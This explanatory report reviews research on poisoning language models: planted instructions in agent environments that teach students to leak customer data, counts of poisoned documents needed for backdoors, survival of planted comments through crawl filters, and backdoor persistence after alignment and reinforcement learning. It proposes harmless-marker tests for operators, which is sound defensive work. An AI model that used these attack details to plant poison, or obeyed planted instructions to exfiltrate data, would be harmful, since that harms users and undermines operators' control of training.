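ΔL_q ≈ −η ∇L_d · ∇L_q

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and training on the document also improves the answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the gradients of the reliable source's definitions were more closely aligned with those of the matching questions. The model predicted the text of both sources equally well during training, so the training loss did not show that it was learning more from the reliable one.

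This would be weak protection against a malicious page. When the researchers made each source's record 95% consistent instead of 100%, the model absorbed false definitions from the reliable source more than true ones from the unreliable source. An attacker who can edit a page on a trusted site would therefore benefit from that site's record. The model also didn't discount unknown sources. On one test, it learned more from a source with no record than from the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain.

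The effect was stronger in larger models and weaker with larger batches. It almost disappeared when the researchers trained on all the data at once, but the model then learned less of everything. The study used toy data in which each definition carried a consistent source label. A pipeline that strips out web addresses and site names before training would remove any such label.

Slocum and colleagues looked for source effects in more realistic documents and found almost none. They rewrote their documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or nobody, and the model learned the false claims equally well each time. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened some of the results, but this also made the documents more generic.

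Even explicit warnings had little effect. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that its content was false, and in another test they listed the specific errors. When asked, the model could easily tell from the notice that a document was untrustworthy. In training, it still learned the plausible claims about as well as it had without warnings, but it learned the egregious ones less well. An operator therefore can't make a page safe to train on by labelling it "unverified", though the label might help a model that is only reading the page.

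One kind of label did work. The researchers trained the model on conversations that included an instruction to pretend a false claim was true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the claim as true. The same approach was less effective with ordinary documents. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to play a role without changing its normal answers. This might suit someone designing a training format, but web pages aren't formatted as conversations.

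### A test for false claims

An operator can test for false claims with harmless test pages, such as the bridge page with its wrong year. The questions should cover more than the sentence on the page:

- Ask for the year directly, in the page's words and in different ones.
- Ask which bridge opened in 1931, and how old the bridge was in 1950.
- Give the model a task that needs the year, such as writing a timeline of the town.
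- Challenge its answer, and separately ask it to find the error in a text containing the false year.
- Ask about other bridges and about unrelated subjects, and count how often this bridge comes up.
- Repeat the direct question in another language.

These questions can give conflicting results. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false law of gravity. It used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A reviewer who had only asked for criticism would have passed that model. Their models, trained only on English documents, also repeated the false claims in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, so a page can affect users who speak another language.

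The question about unrelated subjects matters because narrow training can make a topic come up where it doesn't belong. Without precautions, models in the same study sometimes brought up the trained topic when answering questions only distantly related to it. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced this. Sutradhar and Roger found that training on documents about a single false fact also made a model worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones.

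The operator should ask the model every question before the update, after it, and after an update on a harmless page of similar length. The model updated on the harmless page is a control, like Tang and colleagues' general adapter.

### Predicting an instruction and learning to obey it

A planted instruction raises a different problem because an update can train on the instruction or on what an agent did after reading it. Let o be the ordinary content of a page, j the planted instruction and a the harmful action. Training on the page includes the loss

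−log P(j | o)

which makes the model more likely to write the instruction after similar content. The action a does not appear in this loss. If an agent reads the page and obeys, and the system then trains on the agent's actions, the loss includes

−log P(a | o, j)

which makes the model more likely to take the harmful action when it reads the instruction. This directly raises m, the share of readings in which the model accepts or obeys a page.

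The distinction isn't perfect, because the same weights produce text and actions. Training on a page full of instructions could change how a model responds to such instructions, though it is hard to say in which direction. A page could also contain examples of an agent complying with requests, in which case ordinary next-token training would teach both the request and the response. Antonelli and colleagues' short compliant examples had a strong effect of this kind, but in a chat format that web pages don't normally use. A page could also present the harmful action as a fact about how a website works, and a model that learned the fact might act on it.

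### The environment poisoning experiment

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence on learned obedience. It studies a common way of building agents cheaply, in which a small model (the student) trains on recorded sessions of a larger model (the teacher) working through tasks. The attacker controls only a web page or tool that the teacher encounters, and has no direct access to the records, the training code or either model.

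The researchers used two simulated environments. In τ-Bench, an agent uses tools to help a shop's customers, and the attacker controlled the output of one tool. In WebArena, an agent works on websites modeled on real ones, and the attacker hid text in pages where the agent could read it but a person could not see it. In both, the attacker planted instructions for the agent to send private information to an outside server, which was the customer's personal details in τ-Bench and the user's goal in WebArena.

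For WebArena, the researchers followed an existing method for collecting sessions without human help. Hundreds of copies of Llama 3.1 70B, each with a different personality, explored the websites for up to 40 steps. After every four steps, another copy of the model read a summary and wrote a goal the exploration seemed to serve. Another copy judged whether the session made sense for that goal, and only sessions with high scores went into the training set. A session in which the teacher had leaked data therefore had to get past the labelling and the judging. Boisvert and colleagues describe these judges only for WebArena.

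Many poisoned sessions did get past them. In the WebArena training set, 1,242 of about 54,000 samples (2.3%) contained the harmful action. In the τ-Bench set, 200 of about 4,000 samples (5%) were poisoned. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5 7B on the τ-Bench set and of Llama 3.1 8B on the WebArena set. They then put the planted text into the student's context while it worked on test tasks.

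| Environment and student | Tasks solved before fine-tuning | Tasks solved after | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench, Qwen2.5 7B | 22.6% | 43.8% | 17% | 100% |
| WebArena, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 16.3% | 41% | 91.65% |

This appears to be the closest published comparison of the two routes. Before fine-tuning, the planted text could affect the student only through the context window. Afterwards, the student read the same text with weights trained on examples of a teacher obeying such text. In the earlier example of 500 readings, if nothing blocked the action, the increase on τ-Bench would raise the number of affected sessions from 85 to 500, and the increase on WebArena would raise it from 205 to about 458.

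The poisoned students also became much better at their normal tasks. An agent can leak data and still finish what the user asked for, so a developer who checked only how many tasks the student solved would have thought the update was successful. In a separate WebArena experiment, Boisvert and colleagues poisoned the training data directly, and the harmful action took the agent to another website instead of leaking data. That attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent solved only 5% of its tasks, so an ordinary performance check would have been more likely to reveal the attack.

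### What the increase can and can't be attributed to

The increases are too large to be chance. With three runs of 115 tasks on τ-Bench, a rate of 17% would have a standard error of about two percentage points, assuming the researchers tested the untrained student as often as the trained one. It is less clear whether the poisoned sessions caused the whole increase.

Fine-tuning on any sessions teaches a student to use its tools. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B solved almost no WebArena tasks, and it may sometimes have tried to obey the planted text but failed to produce a valid command. A student fine-tuned only on clean sessions might therefore also obey the planted text more often. Ruling this out would require showing the planted text to such a student, and neither the main experiment nor the appendix reports that test. The appendix includes students fine-tuned on clean sessions, for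 comparison with the direct poisoning experiments, but leaves their attack success rates blank.

A rough calculation suggests that greater competence is unlikely to explain the τ-Bench result. A Qwen2.5 7B student fine-tuned on clean sessions solved 41.7% of tasks, about 1.85 times as many as before. If the rate at which it followed the planted text had risen in the same proportion, the attack would have succeeded about 31% of the time, 69 points below the observed rate. This assumes that both abilities improve together, which nobody has checked. The calculation can't rule out competence as the explanation on WebArena, where the number of tasks solved rose 27-fold, which could account for any increase in attack success.

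The direct poisoning experiments offer better support. Boisvert and colleagues paired the harmful action with a harmless-looking trigger that contained no instruction, so greater capability alone would not explain why an agent leaked data on seeing it. With the same 5% share of poisoned samples, Qwen2.5 7B leaked data in 99.7% of τ-Bench tasks. Poisoned records can evidently teach the action by themselves, so it is reasonable to think they caused most of the increase on τ-Bench. How much of the increase they caused on WebArena remains unknown.

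The students were small, but greater size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. Under direct poisoning, the attack worked as well on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion weights as on the one with 7 billion. The more important difference from current systems may be how often a model follows planted instructions before any training. The best recent models do so in at most 2% of readings, compared with 17% and 41% for these students. No published result shows whether a similar share of poisoned sessions would raise such a model's rate close to 100%.

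A resistant teacher also produces fewer poisoned records. To get 100, an attacker would need about 5,000 readings by a teacher that obeys 2% of the time, but about 240 by one that obeys 41%. If a system trains on its own sessions, the student becomes the next teacher, so an update that raised obedience from 41% to 91.65% would more than double the number of poisoned records the same pages produce in the next round. Boisvert and colleagues trained only one generation, so this feedback is an inference.

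At deployment, the fine-tuned student has to read the planted text again in its context window before it carries out the attack. In the formula for affected sessions, the update raises m but doesn't change r, the share of queries that retrieve the page. Blocking the page or the tool would protect users from that copy of the text, but it wouldn't undo the training, and the attacker could publish the same text elsewhere.

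The researchers used the same planted text in collection and testing, so it is also unclear whether the student became more likely to follow planted instructions in general or only this one. Results from direct poisoning suggest that the answer could depend on the model. After training on the shop's sessions with 5% poisoned, Qwen2.5 3B leaked data in 47% of shop tasks but only 1% of airline tasks. For the 7B model, the rates were 99.7% and 82%.

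### A test for learned obedience

To fill in the missing comparisons, an operator can use a harmless action, such as a call to a dummy tool that only records that something called it. The operator plants an instruction to call this tool in a private test environment, collects sessions, and fine-tunes separate copies of the product's model on:

- clean sessions;
- sessions in which the agent read the instruction and ignored it;
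- sessions in which the agent read the instruction and obeyed it;
- the planted pages as plain text, with no agent actions.

Each copy and the original model should then attempt new tasks with no planted text, the same planted text, a reworded version, and an instruction to do something else. The copy trained on clean sessions shows how competence alone affects the results. The difference between that copy and the one trained on sessions where the model obeyed the planted text is the best measure of what the poisoned sessions taught. Attack rates on the reworded text show whether the model has learned a general habit. Calls to the dummy tool without any planted text would mean that the model no longer needs a trigger to take that action.

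The operator should train the copies on the product's own mixture of data and with the product's own filters, since training only on obedient sessions would exaggerate the risk. The operator should also report how many sessions entered each training set, because a filter that removes long or unusual sessions could make the sets differ in more than obedience.

The sessions in which the agent ignored the instruction could be useful. If the loss covers only the agent's actions, training on these sessions teaches the model to continue the user's task after reading planted text, which might lower m. A system that discards every session containing an attack would lose these examples, but an operator should keep them only after checking that the loss excludes the pages.

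## Estimating how many poisoned pages an attacker needs

An update can teach a model a false claim or a habit of obeying planted instructions, but only if enough poisoned text gets into the training data. In the main experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, poisoned sessions made up 2.3% and 5% of that data. Few outsiders could supply such a large share to a busy service. A reviewer therefore has to estimate how much poisoned text an attack needs, and how many pages an attacker would have to plant for that much to get through the search engine and the filters.

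Researchers disagree about whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned texts or on their share of the training data. If a system goes from training on 20,000 pages a week to 200,000, the attacker needs ten times as many poisoned pages if the share matters, but no more than before if the number matters.

### Evidence for a fixed count

The best-known evidence for a fixed count comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025). The researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights and trained on about 20 tokens per weight. For the two smaller sizes, the researchers also tried half and twice as much text. They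 scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the 600-million-weight model's. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the shares differed by a factor of more than 20.

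Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit equally well, so these figures only illustrate how little the amount of clean data mattered within the tested range.

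The learning rate mattered much more. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, a backdoor that switched the model's answers to German needed 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success at the lowest learning rate and only 20 at a rate 16 times higher. An operator who raises the learning rate so that the model absorbs news faster also lets an attacker succeed with fewer poisoned examples.

### Other behaviours have other thresholds

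The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from testing one backdoor, planted during pretraining, that makes a model output gibberish. Producing gibberish is probably among the easiest behaviors to teach a model, so attackers who want an agent to leak data may need a different number.

Boisvert and colleagues measured how many poisoned records an attack needs by inserting them directly into the fine-tuning data, rather than planting instructions for an agent to find. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned samples gave an attack success rate of 0%, 80 gave about 1%, and 100 gave 97%. On WebArena, 225 was the smallest number with any effect, and 454 gave 99%. Success rose so sharply on τ-Bench that a reviewer who tested only 80 samples would have called the attack harmless.

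These runs can't settle the dispute because the amount of clean data in each environment stayed about the same. WebArena's threshold was higher by count (225 samples against 80) but lower by share (0.5% against 2%).

The choice of trigger also changed how much poisoned data the attack needed. With 5% of the WebArena data poisoned, a trigger made of random characters succeeded 8.4% of the time, while a meaningful phrase of the same length succeeded 98.2% of the time. Poisoning 25% of the data raised the random trigger's success rate to 59.0%, but reduced the share of tasks the agent solved from 21.6% to 11.4%. An attacker therefore has good reason to use ordinary wording, which is also harder for a filter to detect.

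In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately across 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with four billion weights. Their backdoor made an agent leak the user's credentials once the date reached a chosen year. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate. 750 examples failed when they made up 49% of the data, while about 1,000 often succeeded at much lower shares. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The threshold is also at least seven times the 100 samples that nearly always worked on τ-Bench. The attacker in this study publishes the model and controls all its training, so applying the result to web pages is an inference.

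Near the threshold, results depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same mix of data ended with almost identical training losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The clean data mainly served to keep the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors activated on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority.

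The best evidence that 250 documents may not be enough comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on web text that included poisoned documents, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They counted an attack on a test prompt as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced that command.

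With 250 poisoned documents, the attack's success rate was 0.0% at all three model sizes. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, it was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, in order of model size. Each figure comes from a single run, so the higher rate for the middle size may mean little. When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents for the largest model, the success rate on that model was 10.5% with the rare string and 92.7% with a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request.

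The 250 documents may have failed here because running a command is harder to learn than writing gibberish, or because the clean training that followed removed what the model had learned. Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish backdoor during pretraining, before any clean training. Hu and colleagues could not test theirs at that stage because their models had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests.

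The format of the poison also mattered. Documents that stated the attacker's rule in prose produced the 92.7% rate, while documents that demonstrated it in a conversation produced 3.2%. Most web pages are prose, so being able only to publish pages may limit an attacker less than the earlier results with compliant examples suggested.

A model's size alone is an unreliable basis for estimating how many poisoned pages an attacker needs. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a backdoor that caused misclassification succeeded almost every time on models with one and four billion weights, but only 2% to 15% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. Yet the same Llama model was the most susceptible to a backdoor that removed refusals.

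### When clean text pushes back

The main evidence that the poisoned share of the data matters comes from an attack without a trigger. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to answer ordinary questions briefly while favouring a target, such as Catholicism. They removed every answer that mentioned the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. Those models still became much more likely to name the target as their favourite. At a 40% poisoned share, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. This comparison is narrow because it only doubled the amount of data, whereas Souly and colleagues varied their clean data up to a hundredfold.

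A reader of the researchers' blog post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, suggested that the results differ because training on clean text weakens a general preference but not the response to a rare trigger. A general preference can affect any answer, so every clean example trains against it, whereas a rare trigger never appears in clean text.

A toy calculation makes this more precise. Take all the training texts that answer one question, and suppose a share s of them give a false answer and the rest give the true one. If the model gives the false answer with probability p, its average loss is

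L = −s ln p − (1 − s) ln(1 − p)

Training loss is lowest when p, the model's probability of giving the false answer, equals s, the share of texts on the question that give that answer. With enough training, the model therefore gives the false answer with probability s, however many texts there are. If a trigger appears only in poisoned texts, s is 1. Each additional poisoned text then brings the model closer to always giving the attacker's response, so the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned texts.

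For a false claim, the relevant share, s, is the fraction of pages on the same subject that are poisoned. If a week's training data contains ten genuine pages about the bridge and 40 that give the wrong opening year, s is 80%, even if the 40 are a tiny part of the whole dataset. For a famous bridge with 2,000 genuine pages, the same 40 would make s about 2%. The calculation leaves out the effect of earlier training, but it suggests that adding unrelated pages does little to protect an obscure fact.

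Some results on planted opinions also show a similar effect from a similar number of poisoned tokens, even at a tenth of the share. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on text that included claims favouring one company over a rival, with no trigger. In a model with 65 million weights, a poisoned share of 0.01% raised the preference for the favoured company by 9.5 percentage points. In a model with 709 million weights, which trained on about 11 times as much text, a share of 0.001% raised it by 11.1 points. Each model trained on between 260,000 and 290,000 poisoned tokens.

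Another pair of results from the same study, however, counts against a simple rule that triggers depend on the count and everything else depends on the share. About 600,000 poisoned tokens moved a 150-million-weight model by 16.0 points, and 520,000 moved a 1.3-billion-weight model by 11.2. The comparison is rough because the models also differed in size.

A theory published in September 2026 offers a way to think about when dilution helps. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how poison damages a model's predictions on clean text, not whether a backdoor works. In their experiments, the damage Δ grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share ε:

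Δ ≈ C · ε^b

To explain such exponents, they solved a simpler model with P features and D training samples, in which rare samples carry much of the information. If the number of samples per feature, D/P, stays fixed while the share becomes small, the exponent is b = k/(k + 2), where k describes how rare the extreme samples are. If the data first becomes abundant for every feature and the share then becomes small, b = 2 − 2/k.

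With k = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would reduce the damage about 4-fold when samples per feature are limited and about 22-fold when they are abundant. A rare trigger or an obscure bridge resembles a feature that few clean samples reach, and dilution helps less with such features. The theory doesn't predict how many documents a backdoor needs, so it can't settle the dispute.

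### When clean text helps the attacker

Adding clean data can also make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user whose name served as the trigger. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that contained the name and to none that did not. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

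The proposed explanation is that the poisoned lists leave the cause ambiguous. The name and the task of continuing a list always appear together, so the model tends to attribute the German to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. Clean lists show that the task alone doesn't call for German, which leaves the name. The researchers describe this with a simple regression model:

T = 1 / (1 + C/n_p + C/(A + q·n_c))

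T is the fraction of the behaviour that the model learns, and n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The similarity q ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task without the trigger. A and C are constants, which Clarke and colleagues set to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give T = 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises T to 0.76.

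The number of poisoned examples still limits T, which can't exceed 1/(1 + C/n_p) however much clean data there is. With 250 poisoned examples and the same constants, the limit is 0.14. In the experiments, the attack also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples to work. Mixed with 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, while 500 produced German answers to 18% of prompts containing the name.

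Too much clean data could weaken the attack again. With 500 poisoned lists, the effect faded once each batch (the examples used for one gradient step) averaged fewer than one poisoned list. But the effect persisted with 1,500 poisoned lists among 400,000 clean ones, where each batch averaged 0.48 poisoned lists.

The attack usually worked only when the clean data resembled the poison. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the model never answered in German. Removing the name from every example also stopped the effect, so this result is about triggers and does not contradict Phantom Transfer.

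None of this involved web pages, but a retrieval system might supply the necessary contrast by itself, since pages fetched for similar questions tend to resemble one another. An operator who trains a test model only on suspicious pages and sees no change can't conclude that those pages are harmless. To test that, the operator would also need to include the ordinary pages that would accompany them.

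### From planted text to training text

Some of the text an attacker plants also never reaches training. Graf and colleagues estimated these losses for comments planted on other people's websites. They simulated the comments in saved copies of pages rather than posting them on live sites.

They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use for pretraining, and found comments on 3.4% of them. The software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Filters for formatting, language and quality then kept 5.5% of those. The chance that a planting attempt on a random page reaches the training data is therefore

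0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would need to place only about 6,300 comments, assuming the sites accepted them, though some would block automated posts. The estimate also covers only one set of filters.

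When a model rewrote the pages before training, gibberish and repeated instructions disappeared, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived. Attackers could not plant text through advertisements, because ad text does not appear in the page source that Common Crawl saves.

A search engine changes these odds because it selects pages that match a query, and an attacker can write a page to match. A crawler that samples pages at random doesn't favour the attacker's page. The planted page could appear in the search results almost every time for a question that few pages answer, though established sites might keep it out altogether for a popular question. There appears to be no published comparison of random crawling and search as routes into training, so these claims rest on reasoning rather than measurement.

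An operator should also count how often each malicious page is retrieved. A pretraining dataset may include a page only once, but in the earlier example, 500 queries retrieve the same malicious page. That page would supply 500 training examples if each retrieval led to a lasting update. An attacker could raise the number by repeatedly asking a question that retrieves the page.

Repeated examples may work nearly as well as new ones. In the German experiment, Clarke and colleagues got rates of 72% and 77% from ten passes over 5,000 poisoned lists, and 84% from one pass over 50,000 different lists. An operator should therefore estimate how many times the system trains on poisoned text, which could be far more than the number of malicious addresses.

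### A system that trains on 20,000 pages a week

Suppose a system trains on 20,000 pages a week and keeps the updated weights, and an attacker supplies 40 of those pages. If only the number of poisoned pages matters and the model forgets nothing, the attacker's total passes 250 in the seventh week. The table applies the same arithmetic to other published results.

| Result | Poisoned examples | Week in which the attacker reaches that number |
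|---|---|---|
| Leaking data on τ-Bench, 97% success (Boisvert and colleagues) | 100 | 3 |
| First effect on WebArena (Boisvert and colleagues) | 225 | 6 |
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | 250 | 7 |
| German answers to 18% of prompts with the trigger (Clarke and colleagues) | 500 | 13 |
| Leaking credentials, often at least 90% success (Pallakonda and colleagues) | 1,000 | 25 |
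| Running a command, 0.8% success on the largest model (Hu and colleagues) | 50,000 | 1,250 |

The estimates range from three weeks to 24 years, and none comes from a system that trains on retrieved web pages, so they don't justify treating week seven as a deadline or the six weeks before it as safe.

If the share matters instead, it stays at 0.2% and the attacker gains nothing by waiting. That share may still be enough for an attack. It is twice the share at which Hu and colleagues' largest model reached 92.7%, and more than a thousand times the share that was enough for gibberish in the 13-billion-weight model. However, it is far below the 40% in the Phantom Transfer comparison and the 2.5% that nearly always worked on τ-Bench.

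Forgetting could keep the attacker below a threshold. If each week's training erased more than 16% of the accumulated effect, the total would level off below 250, because 40 ÷ 0.16 = 250. If the operator restarted from the original weights every week and trained only on new pages, the total would never exceed 40.

The effort an attacker needs to supply those 40 pages depends on how the system finds its text. At the survival rates Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would need to post about 1,000 comments a week on pages that accept them. If the system trains on whatever it retrieves, one page returned for 40 queries could be enough.

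### Measuring the threshold

Because published thresholds differ so much, an operator should measure its own with harmless test pages, such as the bridge page with its wrong year. Changing the count and the total separately shows which one matters:

| | 5,000 pages in total | 20,000 pages in total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 test pages | 1% | 0.25% |
| 200 test pages | 4% | 1% |

If the number of poisoned pages determines the outcome, the two results in each row should be similar. If their share of the dataset determines it, the two 1% results should be similar. The operator should again keep the product's own training settings, including the batch size, and record how many genuine pages in each dataset mention the same bridge. A larger dataset might contain more pages that give the right year, and without this record the operator could not tell whether a weaker effect came from dilution or from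 pages that contradict the poisoned ones.

Each combination needs several runs with different random seeds. If an attack fails in all four runs, its true success rate per run could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence, from (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05. The operator should keep adding test pages until the attack works, since failures show only that the threshold is higher than the largest number tested. A cautious limit would be well below the smallest count that succeeded in any run, because an attacker needs to succeed in only one of the operator's updates.

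## Testing how long a poisoned update lasts

Forty poisoned pages a week can add up to a working attack only if enough of their effect survives later training. A change to the weights can fade, persist or grow stronger as the system trains on other text, unlike a note in an assistant's stored memory, which stays the same until someone deletes it. An operator can measure this by teaching a private copy of the model a harmless marker behaviour, continuing its normal training, and checking at intervals whether the behaviour remains.

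*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that developers include harmless backdoors in large training runs. There appears to be no published test of persistence in a system that trains on retrieved pages. The evidence comes from related settings, mostly ones where the attacker poisoned pretraining data or supplied a model that already had a backdoor.

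### A test with harmless markers

The operator should use two markers, because clean text may contradict a false claim but says nothing about a rare trigger. One marker can be the wrong opening year for the bridge. The other can be a call to a dummy tool whenever a chosen phrase appears. The test then has four steps:

1. Train one copy of the model on ordinary pages plus the marker pages, and a second copy on the ordinary pages alone.
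2. Measure how often each copy shows the marker behaviours before any further training.
3. Continue training both copies on the same new pages, with the product's own settings and no marker pages.
4. Repeat the measurement after one, two, four and eight weeks' worth of training, and keep going if the behaviour is still there.

Without the second step, a behaviour that the model never learned would look the same as one that later training removed.

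For the dummy tool, each measurement needs prompts with the trigger, with a similar phrase, and with neither. Souly and colleagues poisoned a 6.9-billion-parameter model near the end of its pretraining so that a trigger made it switch to German. At first, some similar phrases also caused the switch. Further clean training soon stopped this, but the response to the real trigger faded only slowly, so a backdoor can become harder to find by accident as it ages.

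Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, measure persistence as the attack success rate after later training divided by the initial rate. The ratio alone can mislead. They record 100% persistence for a backdoor whose success rate went from 53% to 54%, although the attack worked only about half the time. An operator should report both rates and the number of prompts. If the marker appears in none of 100 prompts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, which would be 15 of the 500 readings in the earlier example.

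### Poison that survives alignment training

Alignment training turns a pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then aligned the models on clean data, first by fine-tuning them on good replies and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two replies.

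Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. The first made the model write gibberish on up to 100% of prompts containing a trigger, while the model behaved normally without the trigger. This attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned. The second made the model repeat its private prompt. The third had no trigger and biased the model's answers to comparisons, such as which of two products is better or which of two rivers is longer.

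The biased comparisons are the closest match to the example of the bridge's wrong opening year. After alignment, models of every size still favoured the attacker's answers more than unpoisoned models did. There is little reason to expect training in politeness and safety to change a model's answers about rivers.

The fourth attack, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect after alignment. The models had not reliably learned the behaviour before alignment, so the lack of effect was not due to alignment.

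A backdoor can also become effective only after clean training. The command-running backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted rarely worked straight after pretraining, but emerged once clean fine-tuning had taught the models the agent format. With the trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests, the attack on the largest model then succeeded on 92.0% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. The rate was 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. An operator who stopped testing after the first low result would have missed the backdoor.

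The larger models also retained more of the backdoor. At the end of training, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in the model with 0.6 billion weights and 51.9% in the model with 1.7 billion. The largest model tested had only 4 billion weights, so how far this trend continues is unknown.

### Why rewarding task success may not help

Boisvert and colleagues tested whether clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor from an agent. They started with models previously trained on data that was 50% poisoned for τ-Bench and 25% poisoned for WebArena. For τ-Bench, they fine-tuned on sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 clean samples, each with only 70 from the kind of task used in the test, and attack success stayed above 90%. For WebArena, they used clean data from the same source as the poisoned data, with the malicious samples removed, and attack success stayed at 100%.

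They also tried reinforcement learning on a τ-Bench model that had been trained on data that was 5% poisoned. They used 200 clean tasks and rewarded the agent only for completing the task. After three passes, the model solved 45.3% of tasks, up from 35.4%, but attack success fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%.

The reason is clear from what the training adjusts. In simplified form, the update follows

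average of A · ∇ log P(a | o; θ)

where o is what the agent has observed, a is the action it took, and A measures how much better that attempt did than other attempts at the same task. The average covers only situations that occur during training. If the trigger never appears, the harmful action that follows it never appears either, so no penalty can make that action less likely. Training on other situations could still change it through the shared weights, but nothing pushes in that direction.

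Adding the trigger to the training tasks would not be enough to remove the behaviour, because an agent that completes the order and leaks the customer's details earns the same reward as one that only completes the order. The reward would also have to penalise the leak. The operator can add that penalty without knowing the trigger, but can't be sure that training will ever provoke a leak.

### When clean fine-tuning removes most of a backdoor

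A similar experiment on software agents gave a very different result for fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made an agent upload a credentials file when it read a certain comment in code. They then trained the models on clean programming sessions for 3,000 updates, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded solving the task.

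| Model size | Attack success at the start | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, though the rate went up and down, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. In a second test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point in the session, the 30-billion-weight model went from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With 100 prompts per test, that increase is about 1.5 standard errors, so it may be due to chance. The trigger's position made a clearer difference for the 7-billion-weight model, which ended at 2% with an early trigger and 20% with a randomly placed one. A marker test should therefore put the trigger where a real page or tool output would put it.

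Zhan and colleagues offer an explanation that may also account for why their result differs from Boisvert and colleagues'. It uses the same gradient approximation that explained how a model can learn more from a reliable source. Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the gradients for the backdoor behaviour and the clean data point in similar directions, and weakens it if they conflict. When it weakens, how long the backdoor lasts depends on how well the model had learned it.

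Zhan and colleagues gave the same clean training to versions of one model that started with backdoors of different strengths. After training, attacks succeeded 23% of the time on the version with the weakest backdoor and up to 95% of the time on the version with the strongest. Boisvert and colleagues' heavily poisoned models may simply have started with stronger backdoors, though nobody has compared the two directly.

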